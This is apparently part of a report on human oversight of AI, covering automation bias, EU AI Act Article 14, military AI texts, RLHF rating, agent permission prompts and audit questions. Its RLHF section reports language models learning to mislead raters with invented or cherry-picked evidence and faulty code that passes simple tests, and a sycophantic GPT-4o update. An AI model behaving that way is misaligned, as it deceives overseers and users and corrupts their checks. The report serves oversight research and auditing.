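| Adjustable algorithm | Untested | Probably fewer, since more people use the algorithm | Untested | Untested |
| Explanations matched to current trust | Fewer when trust is high | Fewer when trust is low | Untested | Helps at both extremes, in small samples |
| Help matched to need for cognition | Better overall accuracy | Better overall accuracy | Helps both groups | Untested |

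## Judging oversight rules that expect reviewers to distrust AI

Unlike employers, who can redesign a review around the people who do it, lawmakers, diplomats and AI companies write rules for reviewers they will never meet. Those rules often work only if reviewers notice and reject bad outputs. This is true of the EU's AI Act, international wording on military AI, the human ratings companies use to train AI models, and the permission requests AI agents send to users.

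### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and public services. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, the provider that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also supply it to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

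- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it goes wrong
- remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that starts using a hiring tool in mid-2027 may therefore never have to meet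 Article 14 if the tool's design doesn't change significantly. The regulation also softened a duty on companies to ensure that staff have enough AI literacy, and now requires them only to take measures to support its development.

The clause on automation bias assumes that reviewers who know about the tendency will resist it. The evidence for this is weak, since general warnings clearly reduced errors in only one of the two experiments described earlier. Reviewers who know that a system is sometimes wrong still have to work out whether it is wrong in a given case.

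### Who has to prevent automation bias, and who can prove it

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) report that, as far as they could establish, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, not algorithm aversion. They also found a mismatch between who must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias and who controls its causes. The provider has that duty but controls only the system's design and instructions. The deployer decides who reviews, how many cases they get, what training they receive and whether they answer for mistakes.

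Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to help reviewers stay aware of this bias, to the extent that they control its causes. This is a reasonable interpretation, but no court has confirmed it. If courts reject it, a provider could meet its duty by including a paragraph about the bias in the manual, even if the deployer gives each reviewer 300 cases a day.

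The split could also distort system design. A provider worried about being blamed for over-reliance could make its system express doubt about its outputs, which would encourage reviewers to overrule it. Rejecting good outputs would then harm the deployer and any applicant or patient wrongly turned down as a result.

The rule is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. A provider could argue that it only had to make awareness possible. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so providers must check whether their measures worked. Their reading gives the rule a purpose, but the text also limits the duty to what is "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could still argue that testing reviewers would be too expensive.

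Even under the stricter reading, someone has to show that automation bias occurred. One wrong approval proves little, because a careful reviewer would also miss some errors. Repeating the work afterwards as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers knew about automation bias and check the timing of their decisions for signs of inattention.

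Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The list fails the provider's test, but one more woman would have made the rates equal, EU discrimination law doesn't use a fixed ratio, and a reviewer who approves the list may have good reason to think the process was fair. An expert would have to decide what fairness required before calling the approval automation bias.

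The Act also makes an assumption about reviewers before Article 14 applies, when providers classify their own systems. A provider can classify its system as not high-risk if, for example, the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider doesn't have to consider automation bias, even though it is a reason to doubt that a system "only" supports a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to check their systems against the clause on automation bias before claiming the exemption. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including other biases. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require anything so costly.

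### Military rules on automation bias

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, also addresses automation bias. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce the risk of this bias. The declaration covers decision-support tools as well as weapons. It isn't legally binding, and it sets up no body to check whether the training happens or works.

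From 2024 to 2026, a UN group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Under their December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The draft described this as one of several steps additional to states' legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked them to delete the reference to "legal obligations" because it wanted the text to become a binding agreement.

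The wording was contested until the end. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another United Nations transcript records one delegation's earlier support for the provision on automation bias, and Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked states to keep the references to preventing bias. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. The December wording is therefore evidence only of what the experts discussed and can't be taken as what states agreed.

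JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia kept the November 2026 review conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Governments did agree to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that states have not decided whether it will be binding.

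A larger gap is that the talks don't cover tools that recommend targets to an officer, who approves each one. The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, and these tools don't fit that definition. Automation bias is most likely to matter with these tools, because the officer's judgement is the only check on each recommendation. The main international wording on automation bias that applies to them is the non-binding declaration.

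Both texts rely heavily on training, but the West Point study couldn't show that training was why its cadets followed wrong advice less often. Officers may also have less time and less information of their own than the cadets had, which would make a wrong recommendation harder to catch.

States could test their training instead of assuming it works. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep a requirement to test autonomous weapons in realistic and variable conditions. A similar test of operators could include wrong recommendations and record how many they reject at the pace of a real operation. Other states might never see the results, because Russia, for one, argues that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

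### How raters' leniency gets into an AI model

Companies also use human judgement to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score a model's answers or choose the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. The method depends on raters giving wrong answers lower ratings than right ones.

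Suppose raters simply approve or reject each answer. If p is the share of answers that are right, F the share of right answers that raters reject and M the share of wrong answers that they approve, then

approval rate = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)M

If a model is right half the time, and raters reject 10% of its right answers and approve 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 65%. If training makes the model right 60% of the time, the approval rate rises to 70%. But it also rises to 70% if accuracy stays the same and the wrong answers become convincing enough for raters to approve 50% of them. Training rewards both changes equally, so the model is likely to learn whichever is easier.

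Leniency doesn't always have this effect. When raters compare two answers, a lenient rater is lenient toward both, so the leniency cancels out. Random mistakes also tend to average out over many ratings, although they slow learning. The harm comes from mistakes that raters share, such as approving false statements that sound confident. A lenient criterion therefore matters mainly when raters judge answers one at a time, while poor sensitivity also matters in comparisons.

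In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on questions about long passages and on programming tasks, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. After training, people were more likely to approve the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 points for the programs. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. These models are now old, but the incentive to mislead remains wherever training depends on the approval of people who can't fully check an answer.

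A similar problem reached the public in 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew it after a few days. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's decision procedure gave their doubts too little weight, and the company released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

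Differences between raters matter because a company chooses whose judgement the model learns from. In the 2026 experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors in AI-labelled data. If most of a company's raters are enthusiastic about AI, its training data may contain more uncorrected mistakes, and the model could repeat them for every user. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't train a model on the results.

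Companies can improve ratings without finding more sceptical raters. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen tested instructions and pay with 307 data annotators in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023). Annotators with clear rules were more accurate than those with vague standards, and extra pay for accuracy also helped. Companies can also give raters more time or tools to check facts. To measure which kinds of mistake raters approve, they can include answers known to be wrong.

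### What approval rates for AI agents show

AI agents that write software or use a computer often ask for permission before they act. The user is supposed to read each request and refuse the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of these requests. It cites the risk that people stop paying attention as a reason to automate some of the decisions.

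Agreement rates don't show which requests users refuse, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are rubber-stamping. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who refuses 70 of the 1,000 could stop all 20 by reading carefully, but might stop only one or two by refusing at random.

There are still good reasons to doubt that users read every request. Harmful requests are rare, refusing one interrupts the work, and the user wants the task finished. As users gain experience, they also let the agent run without individual approval more often, so permission requests cover a smaller share of its actions.

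Asking users to approve fewer requests may protect them better. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections an agent can reach. In the company's own use, this reduced permission requests by 84%, which would cut the 1,000 requests in the example above to 160. If the sandbox removed only harmless requests, the share of harmful ones would rise from 2% to 12.5%, and people tend to catch a larger share of targets when they are more common. The sandbox would also limit the damage from a harmful request that the user approved. But it can't stop harm within the permitted area, such as an agent deleting the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to edit.

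### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, but the policies still make human oversight a condition for using an algorithm in sensitive decisions. As a result, an agency can justify adopting a flawed system on the grounds that a person will check it, the public gets a false sense of security, and the person who signed the decision takes the blame when the system fails.

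The argument holds even if reviewers catch many errors, as long as they catch far fewer than the agency assumed when it approved the system. Suppose a system wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people a year, and the agency accepts this because it expects reviewers to correct 90% of the mistakes, leaving 100 people wrongly refused. If reviewers catch only 44%, the rate at which experts caught planted errors in the teaching-video study described earlier, 560 people are wrongly refused. The agency might not have approved the system if it had expected that many.

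Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and a democratic process would have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. Most oversight rules presume that review works once an agency has appointed a reviewer. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which could not use the algorithm until it had evidence that the oversight works.

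### Building distrust into procedure

Johann Laux, who co-wrote the paper on Article 14, developed a related idea in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Democracies limit officials' powers and terms of office, require reasons for decisions, and let courts overturn those decisions, so they don't depend on each citizen watching every official. Laux applies the same principles to human oversight of AI, assuming that the overseers are fallible too.

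In a review of AI outputs, this could mean that permission to use a system expires unless the system passes a new test. Someone outside the team could audit a sample of accepted outputs, and planted errors could show whether the review still works. These checks don't depend on reviewers feeling suspicious, so they also suit a team whose members have different attitudes to AI.

Article 14 contains one check of this kind. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, the deployer may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A false match gets through only if both people accept it. This is safer than using one reviewer, though less so if the two tend to make the same mistakes. But the requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.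 A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Procedures can also decay. Two reviewers may each rely on the other, as happened in some of the experiments on shared monitoring. An auditor may confirm that a form has two signatures without checking whether either signer looked at the evidence. Institutionalised distrust therefore still depends on people who notice problems, but it needs fewer of them and gives them time and data to do it.

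### The case for keeping human review

Even imperfect reviewers catch errors. In the mammogram study described earlier, second readers removed about half of the first readers' false alarms. In a case like Green's, reviewers who caught 44% of 1,000 wrong refusals a year would still spare 440 people. Removing those reviewers because they miss the other 560 would make matters worse unless something better replaced them. Green's argument is a strong reason not to count on reviewers when approving a system, but a much weaker reason to remove them once it is running.

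Human review also protects rights that have little to do with average accuracy. A benefits claimant may need to explain a fact that no database contains, and a person can listen and change the decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which the EU's highest court considered what determined the outcome rather than who had formal authority. If a lender's decision rests decisively on an automated score, it can count as automated even when an employee could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could fully comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under the GDPR. The right to human review therefore offers little protection unless reviewers sometimes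 depart from the system's answer for good reasons.

The remaining argument concerns responsibility. Under the UN experts' December draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons because they can't transfer responsibility to machines. When a reviewer is named, a victim can question them and a court can hold them to account. But it is unfair to blame a reviewer who had 20 seconds to decide, couldn't see the evidence and had a manager who complained about every rejection. The people who designed the review are then responsible, and a good record of the reviewer's working conditions helps to establish that.

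Laux and Ruschemeier offer another defence of the AI Act's focus on over-reliance alone. Lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human mistakes so that humans keep making the decisions. This choice is coherent, but it also depends on how reviewers behave, because a reviewer who accepts nearly every output, right or wrong, leaves the decision to the system.

### What an auditor should ask

It is easy to check compliance with rules that require awareness, training or a signature, but compliance is weak evidence that a review works. An auditor needs evidence of what reviewers did, and some of the records that are easiest to collect are also easy to misread. A quick approval, for instance, can come from skill or inattention, so the auditor should compare decision times with results on planted errors and with records of whether the reviewer opened the source document.

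| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones? | Results on planted errors and on outputs known to be right, for each serious type of error |
| Does the result depend on who is on duty? | Each reviewer's results, with confidence intervals, or a team result if there are too few planted errors to judge individuals |
| Could a careful reviewer have found the error? | An independent expert's attempt to find it, using only the information and time the reviewer had |
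| Do the reviewers look at that information? | Records of which sources they opened, and for how long, on an ordinary working day |
| Can they reject an output without suffering for it? | Productivity targets, managers' responses to past rejections, and confidential interviews with reviewers |
| Does a rejection change the final decision? | A sample of rejected outputs, traced to what happened to the person or case concerned |
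| Who has to fix each cause of over-reliance? | A contract that assigns the interface, instructions, workload and training to the provider or the deployer, with records of changes made |
| What happens if the reviewer misses an error? | A test in which someone deliberately approves a harmful output or action, to see whether another safeguard stops it or whether staff can undo it |
| If human ratings train the model, which mistakes do raters reward? | Ratings of answers known to be wrong, compared with the judgements of experts who had enough time to check them |
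| Would the organisation still use the system if the review were no better than it measures? | The original decision to adopt the system, recalculated with the measured catch rate in place of the assumed one |
| Who can suspend the system, and at what point? | A written error threshold, a named person with authority to act on it, and a record of a drill or a real suspension |
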